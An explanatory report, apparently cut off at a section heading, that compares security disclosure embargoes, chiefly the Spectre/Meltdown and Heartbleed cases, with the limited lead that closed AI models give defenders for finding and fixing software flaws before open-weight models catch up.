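# Security disclosure embargoes as precedents for using a closed AI model's lead defensively

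## What is a disclosure embargo, and why compare it with an AI model's lead?

A disclosure embargo is a period in which the people who know about a security flaw agree to keep it secret until a set date. Someone finds a flaw in a program or computer chip that attackers could use and tells the people who can fix it. The secrecy gives them time to have a fix ready by the time everyone else, including attackers, learns of the flaw. An embargo can last for days, as in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, or for months, as in 2017 with Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

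An embargo is one kind of defensive window, a limited period in which defenders can act on knowledge or tools that attackers generally lack. The most capable AI models create another, because they can now find security flaws by themselves, and for some months after such a model appears, its developer can decide who uses it. This report compares the two because embargoes have a much longer record.

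### An invented example

Suppose that two volunteers, called maintainers, look after a free software library that opens picture files. A library is ready-made code that other programs build in. A phone maker, an online photo service and a manufacturer of hospital scanners all use this one. These three companies are vendors, meaning that they make products the library's faults would affect. They are downstream of the library because they must take any correction from it.

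Every picture file begins with a record of the picture's size, and the library does not check that the record is correct. If the recorded size is small but the picture is large, the program writes past the memory reserved for the picture. The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something forbidden. A researcher notices it and, to show that it matters, builds a picture that takes over any phone that displays it. Her picture is an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. The volunteers can remove the flaw with a patch, an update that adds a few lines of code to check the real size. Until they have written it, phone owners could stop their messaging apps from displaying pictures automatically. This would be a mitigation, which makes a flaw harder to exploit but leaves it in place.

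In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual approach, the researcher reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows on an agreed or fixed date. If she published at once, she would warn the phone owners but also equip the thieves. If she told only the volunteers and left the rest to them, they might never act. If she doesn't know which companies use the library, she can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and many vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

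The embargo is the secret part of this process. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines it as an informal agreement among the participants in a case not to publish until some future point. Because it is not a contract, participants can refuse it or leave it without being punished by a court, but they risk being left out of the next case. An embargo needs an unambiguous end date, and CERT/CC recommends a length of a few days to a few months because longer embargoes fail more often. Embargoes also fail more often when they include more people. The *Embargo Policy* of CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, forbids insiders even to hint at the flaw. Hints are risky because, in CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who hears only that some feature of a product has a flaw can often find it.

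The agreement also doesn't bind anyone outside it. A criminal gang could study the same picture library in April and find the flaw, or an honest stranger could spot the missing check and post it online. Either would be rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a flaw that is still secret. For this reason, CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says every embargo depends on people who are indifferent to the plans of those inside it.

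### Six dates and three intervals

Six dates are enough to describe most cases. For the picture library they might fall as follows.

| Date | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Flaw found | 1 March: the researcher notices the missing check |
| First vendor told | 3 March: she writes to the two volunteers |
| Others told | 20 March: the volunteers warn the phone maker and the photo service |
| Fix ready | 25 April: the new code passes its tests |
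| Public disclosure | 15 May: the volunteers release the patch and describe the flaw |
| Fix widely installed | 30 September: nine in ten affected devices run the corrected code |

Maintainers count as a vendor for the second date. The list closely follows the model in CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, which also includes the publication of an exploit and the first observed attack. Those two events have no fixed place in the order. An attack can come before the vendor hears of the flaw, years after the patch, or never.

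The dates give three intervals. The embargo runs from the day the first vendor learns of the flaw to public disclosure, which is 73 days in this example. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which states the rules of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, defines the patch gap as the time between the release of a fix and the user's installing it. Measured to the date of wide installation, the patch gap here is 138 days. Total exposure runs from the finding of the flaw to wide installation. It lasts 213 days, made up of the embargo, the patch gap and the two days before the researcher wrote her report. If a vendor misses its deadline and the finder publishes anyway, total exposure also includes the time when the flaw is public but has no patch, which belongs to neither the embargo nor the patch gap.

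"Widely installed" has no natural threshold, so nine in ten is an arbitrary choice. Where the records allow it, the better measure is patch coverage, which is the share of affected systems that have the fix on a given date.

The scanner manufacturer is missing from the table because nobody told it about the flaw before the public announcement on 15 May. It then has to build the volunteers' patch into its own software, and it sends an update to hospitals in July. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the delay when a fix exists at the source but companies downstream have not yet put it into their products. Willis points out that a flaw is fixed for users only once they have the update on their own devices, so the volunteers' patch does not protect the hospitals until they install the manufacturer's update.

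An embargo gives vendors time to make fixes, but most installation happens after it ends. CERT/CC describes the purpose as delaying disclosure while defences are being prepared, for instance until a reasonable number of vendors have finished their fixes. It does not require that anyone has installed them. Keeping a flaw secret until users have installed the fix is difficult because they must first receive the patch, and anyone who receives it can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. Project Zero (2019) therefore treats a public patch to a program's source code as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has marked it as a security fix. Vendors sometimes include a fix in an ordinary update without mentioning it, but CERT/CC thinks it unlikely that such a fix will reach users' machines before news of the flaw does.

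Large cloud companies avoid the problem because they run the software they sell. The photo service in the example, warned on 20 March, can fix its own servers on 26 April, protecting its customers nearly three weeks before they hear about the danger. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* puts this outcome, "fix deployed before public awareness", at the top of its list of desirable sequences. Outcomes are worse for ordinary software, because somebody has to act on each machine, and worst for connected devices such as the scanners. The CERT guide warns that some of these devices need a physical replacement, which may never come.

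### Where the 90 days came from

An embargo customarily lasts 90 days, a compromise between indefinite secrecy and immediate publication. Many finders used to report a flaw privately and let the vendor decide when, or whether, to disclose it. Others practised full disclosure, publishing every detail at once, sometimes without telling the vendor. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) sets out the case for each. Private reporting spares users from attack while the vendor works on a fix, whereas full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor and lets users protect themselves against a flaw that criminals may already be using. Google complained that vendors had come to use the convention of private reporting as an excuse for delay, sometimes for years, and proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely deployed software. Project Zero describes similar delays in the same period.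 Its researchers had left the timing to vendors for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never arrived.

Project Zero settled on a 90-day deadline, and in February 2015 Google (2015) adopted it for the whole company as a "middle-of-the-road" figure. It fell between the 45 days after which CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides for publication, whether or not a patch exists, and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers. Google also had evidence that vendors could meet the deadline, since 85% of the 154 Project Zero flaws fixed by then had been fixed within 90 days. When Google published a flaw on schedule against Microsoft's wishes, Microsoft's Chris Betz replied that "what's right for Google is not always right for customers", as eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher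 Tensions* reports.

*Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the industry has nonetheless largely converged on 90 days, although organisations start the clock at different points. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its own search for flaws, the AI company Anthropic counts the 90 days from discovery, whereas Project Zero counts them from the report to the vendor. But Project Zero announced in November 2026 that it would cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, because AI has made flaws much quicker to find and exploit.

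### Closed models, open-weight models and the lead

A closed AI model is one that people can use only through its developer, who can monitor what they do and refuse them access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two kinds' skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from July 2026. The post explains that if a customer of a closed model starts breaking into networks with it, the developer can ban the customer, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options by releasing the parameters, because users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. Releasing a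 model's parameters is like publishing a security flaw in that neither can be undone.

In AISI's tests, the most capable models have consistently been closed, with open-weight models some months behind (four to seven, according to its July estimate). The lead is the time from when a closed model first shows a capability to when an open-weight model matches it. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems, since they can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

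In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues on grounds of cost for using the lead while it lasts instead of trying to make it permanent. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands would therefore require controls on more and more people and machines, and the controls would work less and less well. Toner prefers to think of the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The preparation need not involve AI. Her examples include training the operators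 of critical infrastructure and planning the recovery from a large attack. She says that a buffer could still prove too short or the necessary changes too hard.

Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partner organisations use a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. The company withheld the model from the public because it judged that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, see such restricted access as a head start in which defenders can sort the newly found flaws, fix them and distribute the patches before attackers gain the same ability. They also see drawbacks, because restricting access delays the model's benefits to the public, makes the developer's claims harder for outsiders to check, and divides organisations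 into those with access and those without.

During an embargo, a small group that knows about one flaw uses the time to make a fix before everybody knows. A closed AI model's lead also gives a small group time, but this group has a tool that finds flaws in large numbers, and it uses the time to find and fix as many as it can before everybody has the tool. An embargo ends with public disclosure, and a lead ends when someone releases an open-weight model of equal skill. Either can end sooner than the insiders planned, an embargo because the flaw leaks or someone else rediscovers it, and a lead because a rival developer catches up early.

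Embargoes also take place within an AI model's lead. Each flaw that a closed model finds must still be reported to a vendor or maintainer, normally under an embargo, and a patch gap follows before users install the fix. If the comparison is sound, a lead should give defenders time to make many fixes, but it should end while a large share of users have yet to install them.

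## What happened during the Spectre and Meltdown embargo?

On 1 June 2017 a researcher on Google's Project Zero team privately told three chip designers that their processors could leak secrets from memory. The public learned of it 216 days later, on 3 January 2018, six days before the agreed date. By then dozens of organisations were inside the embargo, but many others that would have to respond had heard nothing. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at the coordinator CERT/CC, testified about the case to a US Senate committee. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) describes disclosure between one researcher and one vendor as a largely solved problem, and disclosure among many vendors as an unsolved one. Flaws that a closed AI model finds in widely shared software will often have to be disclosed to many vendors.

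### How the processors leaked, and who had to repair them

Both flaws arise from speculative execution, which most modern processors use to save time. Fetching data from main memory can take more than a hundred processor cycles, so instead of waiting, the processor predicts what the program will do next and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Horn (2018), who reported the flaws for Project Zero, explains the leak with a program that checks whether a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. An attacker requests a position far outside the list. While waiting for the list's length, the processor assumes the request is valid, reads a secret value from elsewhere in memory, and uses one bit of that value to choose which of two other locations to load. It then detects the mistake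 and discards the value. The attacker times a read of each location to find which one is in the cache, and so recovers the bit. By repeating this process, Horn read the memory of the Linux kernel, the protected core of the operating system, at about 2,000 bytes per second. Another of his programs ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out, and read the memory of the physical machine underneath.

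Horn described three variants. The first two became known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown. No single company could fix them. The fault lay in chips that people already owned, and Manion expected that only redesigned hardware would fully remove most of it. Chip makers could change some of a processor's behaviour by updating its microcode, or internal instructions, but operating systems generally had to change as well. Operating systems could protect against Meltdown by hiding the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. Browsers also needed changes because a malicious website can run code on a visitor's machine. Cloud companies were at greatest risk because they run many customers' programs on the same chip. Google warned in *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) that each variant needed its own protection. Schneier notes in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that computer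 makers and application vendors then had to adapt the chip makers' patches and distribute them.

### Seven months of secrecy

Horn found the flaws in April, according to the Daily Herald, and emailed Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June. In The Verge's reconstruction (2018), the email gave just enough detail to get the companies' attention, including a working exploit against Intel and AMD processors. Horn left them to work out which of their products had the flaw and to notify anyone else affected. He asked them not to share information "unnecessarily" and mentioned that he had not told other parts of Google.

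A Google researcher had reported the flaws, and the chip makers assumed that Google's own security staff already knew about them. As a result, the incident response team at Google, one of the world's largest cloud operators, heard nothing until mid-July, 45 days after the report. Matt Linton, a member of that team, described the delay at a security conference in August 2018, on a panel with Eric Doerr of Microsoft and Christopher Robinson of the Linux company Red Hat. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports the discussion.

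Under Project Zero's usual 90-day rule, Horn would have published on 30 August. But the team's public records show that it granted a "deadline grace" on 7 August, as SearchSecurity reported in *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures*. The companies later attributed the extension to the complexity of the flaws and their mitigations. The new date, 9 January, was the day of Microsoft's monthly patch release.

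For the first five months the companies worked in what the panel called a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement: each vendor dealt with the chip makers and seldom with other vendors. Robinson said that the chip makers did not often talk to one another either. The repair effort did not include browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other participants that it had built an exploit that worked through one. In early November the chip makers, the researchers and a few large vendors met face to face. "Up until then, we were all afraid to talk to one another," Linton said. Paul Turner of Google explained Retpoline, his mitigation for one of the Spectre variants, to competitors, and Doerr thought that collaboration improved by an order of magnitude.

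Computer makers were told later still. According to a confidential Intel memo seen by SearchSecurity, Intel first told them about one of the Spectre variants on 29 November. Red Hat received official notice at about the same time.

| When they learned or joined | Who | Days left before publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | 216 |
| By 11 June | Chip companies that design their own processors to Arm's specification | about 206 |
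| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | about 170 |
| Late October | Teams working on web browsers | about 70 |
| 29 November | Computer makers supplied by Intel | 35 |
| End of November | Red Hat | about 35 |

The computer makers therefore had five weeks of the seven-month embargo to prepare. They had even less time with the fix itself, because Intel released its first Spectre microcode to outside companies on 24 December, ten days before publication. If the original publication date had held, they would have had sixteen days, including Christmas and New Year.

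### Other teams found the same flaws

Horn lists ten researchers outside Project Zero who also reported the flaws before they became public. Four of them, Michael Schwarz, Daniel Gruss, Moritz Lipp and Stefan Mangard, worked at Graz University of Technology in Austria. They finished an exploit on 3 December and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later Intel replied that it already knew and that the matter was secret, and it gave them a date when they could publish. Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of Cyberus Technology had also found Meltdown independently, as Fortune (2018) reported.

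Anders Fogh, a security consultant based in Germany who came close to finding Meltdown himself, explains the coincidence in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018). He compares processor research to mapping unexplored country. Researchers start from the same published map, so they tend to explore in the same direction. Studies of how caches leak information date from about 2005. By the end of 2016, other papers had shown that a processor carries out much of a forbidden read before blocking it, and that its branch predictions leak information. Fogh writes that Meltdown was by then "a single blind spot on the map". He tried to read kernel memory through forbidden reads in his spare time and published a negative result in July 2017, unaware of Horn's earlier report.

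Work on the patches may also have prompted some outside researchers to look for the flaws. The Daily Herald quotes Schwarz's team as wondering why developers were putting so much effort into certain Linux patches without explaining all of them. The team concluded that the companies must be rushing to block a much more serious attack. If so, the Graz discovery was independent of Horn's report but not of the embargo, since outsiders could tell from the insiders' patching where to look.

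All of these finders reported what they found, but others could have found the flaws and kept quiet. Meltdown and Spectre had been in processors for about two decades, and one expert told Communications of the ACM that "we have no idea" whether the US National Security Agency or another country had used the weakness in that time.

### How the secret came out

Companies that write closed software could hide what they were doing. Microsoft put an early patch into test versions of Windows in November without saying what it was for, and on 14 December Amazon warned cloud customers of a wave of restarts planned for 5 January. Linux had to be fixed too, because it runs most cloud servers, but its developers could not work this way because they post and discuss code changes in public.

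Earlier in 2017, the Graz researchers had published a defence called KAISER, which keeps the kernel's memory out of the page tables, the records a processor uses to find data, while an ordinary program is running. They had designed it to stop attackers from learning where the kernel sits in memory, a lesser problem than reading its contents, but it also blocks Meltdown. This gave developers a partial cover story, since they could discuss the patches publicly as protection against the lesser problem. A version for Linux appeared at the end of October, and on 4 December Gleixner (2017), a senior kernel developer, posted a series of 60 patches under the new name of kernel page-table isolation.

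The cover story did not explain why developers were rushing the change. On 20 December, Corbet (2017), who edits the Linux news site LWN, estimated in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that it would slow computers by about 5%. Developers would normally have argued for years over a change that was so fundamental and slowed computers so much. Instead, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, had just accepted the preparatory patches at a stage reserved for important fixes, and he expected developers to add the change to older versions too. Corbet wrote that the work had "all the markings of a security patch" with a deadline. Torvalds merged the rest in the last days of December, which Corbet again noted was very late in the development cycle.

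Readers of the mailing list now knew that something was wrong with the way processors guarded the kernel, but not what. The patch treated every processor of the common x86 type as insecure, including AMD's, and so would have slowed them all. On 26 December Tom Lendacky, an engineer at AMD, asked for an exception because AMD's chips did not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach protected data in this way. Chris Williams of the technology news site The Register told The Verge that no one had mentioned speculative memory references until then, and called this "the trigger". Once people knew to look at speculation, they could find the outline of the attack in Fogh's failed experiment and other published research.

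python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches*, an anonymous blog post from New Year's Day 2018, shows how much an outsider could infer. The blogger professed no great interest in security and had a few free hours. They noticed that somebody had removed comments from the Linux code and left out the main documentation file, that Microsoft had begun a similar change, and that employees of Intel, Amazon and Google were receiving emails about the patches. From this the blogger correctly deduced that there was an embargoed hardware flaw that probably threatened cloud providers, but wrongly suspected Rowhammer, a known weakness in memory chips.

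The Register published its article about an "Intel processor design flaw" on 2 January. The next morning brainsmoke, a kernel researcher outside the embargo who had used the rumours as a guide, tweeted a screenshot of a working exploit. Google then told the other participants that the embargo would end at 2 p.m. Pacific time that day. Google said publicly that it did this because press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk that somebody would exploit the flaws.

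Williams defended his decision to publish by arguing that anyone clever enough to exploit the flaw could have worked it out without The Register. He has some support in how quickly brainsmoke did so, although brainsmoke had also read the article's clues. Manion dates the first public information to November and thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large. Doerr was surprised that it had lasted so long with thousands of people involved. Outsiders learned of the flaw through work that the repair required, and through one engineer's accurate explanation of why his company's chips did not need the repair. None of these accounts describes an insider giving Horn's report to the press.

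### Who heard late or not at all

CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's team for issuing security warnings, learned of the vulnerabilities only when the researchers' websites went live. In its first advisory, CERT/CC listed replacing the processor as the only solution. Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, called this advice ridiculous because no unaffected processors were on sale. A few days later, CERT/CC recommended installing patches instead. Will Dormann, a CERT/CC analyst, said that earlier warning would have let it write a more accurate document.

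Vendors that dealt directly with the chip makers fared best. Arm licenses designs to other companies and sells no chips. According to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018), within 10 days it told its "architecture partners", who design their own processors and had to check them. Its "implementation partners", who manufacture Arm's finished designs, heard only in January 2018, because Arm would be supplying their mitigations. Robinson had to be "very vocal" to bring in other commercial Linux companies, even though those companies helped to write the fixes. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman publicly criticised how the companies had handled it, according to All About Circuits.

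Smaller cloud firms such as DigitalOcean were unprepared, as SecurityWeek reported, and so was OpenBSD, a free operating system run by volunteers. Coordinators sometimes do not notify a vendor whose disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo, and Manion thought this "may have been a factor" in why some vendors heard nothing. He cited the handling of OpenBSD during KRACK, a set of Wi-Fi flaws published in October 2017, as an example. This practice can leave a vendor that insists on releasing fixes quickly with no time to prepare them.

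On 24 January 2018 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to the heads of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to ask who had proposed the embargo. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that the committee also asked why the embargo had left out health care, manufacturing and energy companies. Intel (2018) replied on 31 January that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. These included some of its customers, because Intel sells components and its customers have to deliver the updates. Intel also said that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws and had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January.

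Intel also argued that industrial control computers were probably at low risk. An attacker has to run code on the target machine, and most of these computers either have no network connection or cannot run new programs. Intel wrote that even if some were vulnerable, warning their operators would not have produced mitigations any faster and would have made a leak more likely.

That argument is sound if the only use of early notice is to write the fix, but operators also have to decide whether to install it. Manion advised against installing these updates on industrial control and other safety-critical systems without significant testing, and an operator who first hears of a flaw from the news has had no time to plan that testing. Public advisers also need time, as CERT/CC's mistaken notice showed. Manion knew of no leaks from the federal response teams, and of only a few from organisations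 that CERT/CC had told privately over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Ordinary cases may be a poor guide to a secret this valuable, but the clues in this case came from Linux developers and a chip maker, who would have been on even the shortest list of those to notify.

The companies' replies also leave it unclear who was in charge. Intel said that Project Zero had set the disclosure date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, Google said that Project Zero notifies the vendors, who then decide whether to tell governments or anyone else. Linton likewise said that the chip makers "owned the embargo". So Project Zero controlled when the embargo ended, while the vendors controlled who was told, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they had left out anyone who needed to know.

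Intel declined to attend the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 11 July 2018. MeriTalk reports that John Thune, the committee's chairman, said only IBM, of the companies the committee had questioned, reported contacting the US government before publication. Senators were more troubled that Intel had reportedly told Chinese customers first. According to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018), they feared that foreign governments might hear of such flaws before American officials did. Intel's letter to the House had not named the customers it told. Manion pointed out that it is hard to avoid notifying foreign companies about a worldwide flaw, and that nobody can really control those companies' relations with their own governments (Defense One, 2018).

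Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, told the senators that the company had not informed officials because the case was so complex and unprecedented. Manion called the delay in telling the Department of Homeland Security "probably too long", but he also saw a difficulty for vendors, because a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and a vendor that informs one government has to explain why it did not inform the others. Microsoft already had a programme that warned qualifying governments five days before a scheduled disclosure. In this case, the warning would have gone out on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public.

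### What was ready on the day

The large cloud companies were nearly ready when the flaws became public. Amazon said on 3 January that all but a "small single-digit percentage" of the machines in its main computing service were already protected, and that it would protect the rest within hours. Google had updated its own systems, but some of its cloud customers still had work to do. According to Fortune, the early publication forced some cloud companies to bring their schedules forward by about a week.

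Everyone else had a mixture of finished, unfinished and missing fixes. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for Windows late that evening, as Dark Reading's *Critical Microprocessor Flaws Affect Nearly Every Machine* reported. Android devices with the latest security update were protected, but Google told Chrome users to take further steps. Linux had just added page-table isolation to a test release, and Corbet expected at least two more test releases before the finished version. Google published the code for Retpoline a day late, partly because of the confusion. The Meltdown fixes were then well ahead of those for Spectre, which Schneier said had no patch.

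Some of the fixes did harm. Computers with two families of Intel processor, called Broadwell and Haswell, began to restart unexpectedly after taking the new microcode. In late January Intel withdrew those updates and asked computer makers, cloud providers and software vendors to stop installing them until it had a better version. Manion's testimony lists other failures:

- Microsoft's first Meltdown patches for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer.
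- Windows updates left some machines with AMD processors unable to start.
- Some antivirus programs stopped working with the changed Windows, and the conflict could keep a computer from receiving later security updates.

Even updates that worked properly slowed the machine. Manion thought that individual users might not notice, but that owners of busy servers might have to buy more servers. He also said that individual users might not gain much security from installing the updates.

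Manion blamed the faulty updates on the difficulty of the flaws, the complexity of processors and operating systems and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. The extra six days would have done little to prevent this. Outside companies had had Intel's microcode since 24 December, and Intel was still looking for the cause of the restarts well after 9 January. Testing earlier, with more of the companies that would have to install the updates, would have had a better chance of catching the faults, but it would also have meant telling more people sooner. Manion nevertheless judged the process "reasonably successful", since rival companies had cooperated and the big service providers had protected many users at once, but he thought the vendors had put too much weight on preventing a leak.

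### What the companies and Linux changed

Researchers kept finding related flaws, so the same companies soon had to go through the process again. Arm told affected implementation partners about a fourth variant roughly a month before its publication later in 2018, and also briefed the Department of Homeland Security in advance. Gleixner (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, says that Intel informed the Linux developers reasonably early about L1TF, another processor flaw that year, and let all the participants talk to each other, which it had not done during the first embargo. He still saw "rough edges" in how Intel brought in key people.

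Gleixner was writing in a September 2018 discussion among Linux developers about what to do next time. Kosina (2018), who opened the discussion, thought that Linux could manage ordinary security fixes well but was not ready for hardware flaws like these. He wrote that the fixes had reached Linux users in time, but through a wholly irregular process that did lasting damage to the people involved and their businesses. Lutomirski (2018) put less of the blame on Linux, arguing that the developers "weren't allowed to have a sane process".

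Much of the argument was about non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which companies use to enforce secrecy. Kroah-Hartman said that some developers could not legally sign them. In an exchange with Gleixner and Theodore Ts'o, Lutomirski asked for "the opposite of an NDA", a gentlemen's agreement that would expressly let the relevant people discuss the flaw with each other, whatever contracts their employers had signed. He also wanted a fixed end date, permission to release patches on that date, and a right for developers to refuse an extension. His terms would have prevented the isolation of the first five months and possibly the long extension.

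The result was a written procedure. Kernel developers, Linux distributors and company lawyers had reviewed a draft of it by July 2019, according to Gleixner (2019) in *Documentation/admin-guide*. *Embargoed hardware issues*, in the Linux kernel documentation, assigns hardware flaws to a security team separate from the one that handles ordinary software flaws. It explains that a hardware flaw usually affects every operating system, and that fixing one can require changing software, microcode and firmware together. The procedure uses a memorandum of understanding instead of a non-disclosure agreement, so developers can help without signing a contract with the chip maker.

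## What happened with Heartbleed, where secrecy lasted days?

Heartbleed became public in April 2014, almost four years before Spectre and Meltdown, and its embargo lasted six days, compared with seven months for theirs. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Its maintainers could fix it with a small change to one program, so rival companies did not have to work together for months as they did on the processor flaws. But every affected website then had to install the fix, which did not undo any earlier theft.

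### Why a patch was not enough

OpenSSL 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a "heartbeat" function that lets a computer check that the one it is connected to is still there. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. Like the invented picture library, OpenSSL did not check the length that the sender stated. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes in all.

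The attacker could not choose which part of memory to read, but could repeat the request indefinitely. Site owners could find no trace of these attacks in OpenSSL's logs because OpenSSL did not record heartbeat messages, as Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues point out in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014).

The memory might contain passwords or, worse, the site's private key. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to a public key. Anyone who has the matching private key can pose as the site. At first it was unclear whether Heartbleed could expose these keys. CloudFlare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, attacked its own test server and found no trace of a private key. On 11 April it put a vulnerable server online and challenged the public to steal the key. Two people did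 so that day, one with at least 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000, according to Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*. In *The Heartbleed Aftermath*, CloudFlare explained that its test had failed because the server had too little traffic. A busy server leaves more remnants of the key in the memory that Heartbleed can read. CloudFlare now thought a dedicated attacker could get a key within two hours.

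A site's owner therefore had to install the patch, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the issuing authority revoke the old certificate, which means declaring it invalid. Without revocation, a thief could keep using the old certificate until it expired.

### Two discoveries and a hurried publication

Many of the details come from *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, a thread on the public mailing list oss-security in which developers pieced together the events. Most of the rest come from press reports and later research. Times are in UTC.

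| Date in 2014 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| By 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google writes a patch for its own servers |
| 31 March | CloudFlare fixes its servers |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL |
| 3 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, finds the flaw and tells Finland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, which also delivers other firms' websites, patches its servers |
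| 7 April, 06:10 | Red Hat alerts other makers of operating systems |
| 7 April, about 15:30 | The Finnish agency tells OpenSSL of Codenomicon's find |
| 7 April, about 17:30 | OpenSSL publishes the fix |
| 9 April | Planned date of publication |

The embargo lasted six days, counted from Google's report to OpenSSL. At least 17 days passed between Google's discovery of the bug and publication. This is a minimum because Google would not give the exact date of discovery. The Australian newspaper Illawarra Mercury reported that logs showed a patch on 21 March, and that Google sources said the discovery was no earlier than 1 March.

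The accounts also differ on when the second discovery happened. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), the main study of the flaw and its aftermath, dates it to 2 April. In a correction on 25 April, Jussi Eronen of the Finnish agency put it at about 9:30 a.m. on 3 April, Finnish time. It was still 2 April in California at that hour, which probably explains the difference. Codenomicon came across the flaw while adding features to its testing tools, less than two weeks after Google wrote its patch. By then the mistake had been in public code for two years.

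Eronen's correction also helps with the more contentious question of who told CloudFlare. Kurt Seifried of Red Hat had thought it was Codenomicon or the Finnish agency, and his colleague Vincent Danen wrote that it was not OpenSSL. According to Eronen, Codenomicon told only the agency, and the agency told only OpenSSL. In any case, CloudFlare had fixed its servers three days before Codenomicon found the flaw. The most likely source is therefore Google, or somebody Google had told. Mark Cox of OpenSSL told the Illawarra Mercury that when Google reported the flaw on 1 April, it said it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo" but did not tell him which ones.

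OpenSSL waited until the night of 6 April, American time, to involve the distributions, the organisations that package Linux and similar operating systems and supply most servers with OpenSSL. Red Hat heard first and emailed the others at 06:10 the next morning, giving no details but offering to supply them privately. Durumeric and colleagues list SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux among those notified, but some of them had little chance to use the notice. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian admitted that his team had not replied in time. He believed that Ubuntu had not either, and that SUSE had written but received no answer. Seifried said that Red Hat's worldwide staff would have answered anyone promptly. But Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, who had sent the email, wrote that some requests arrived during his night and that by morning there was no point in answering them because the flaw was public.

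The distributions were supposed to have two days before publication, but OpenSSL published about two hours after the Finnish agency's report reached it. According to Florian Weimer, the first public notice of the code change came at about 17:27, and Durumeric and colleagues give 17:49 for the release announcement. As Seifried understood it, OpenSSL reasoned that if two groups had found the flaw independently, criminals probably had too, so it was better to warn everyone at once. In a Twitter exchange that Solar Designer, a developer at the security project Openwall, copied to the list, a Codenomicon employee wrote that the news had "leaked" but did not know where. But the other accounts describe a decision by OpenSSL. This embargo ended because a second group found the flaw, whereas the one on Spectre and Meltdown ended because of what outsiders deduced from the patches.

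Eronen thought that OpenSSL should have kept the bug secret so that more websites could patch before publication. He accepted that telling more people would have made a leak more likely. His agency had spent several days preparing to notify vendors, but it lost that chance because it reported the bug to OpenSSL.

### The dispute over fairness

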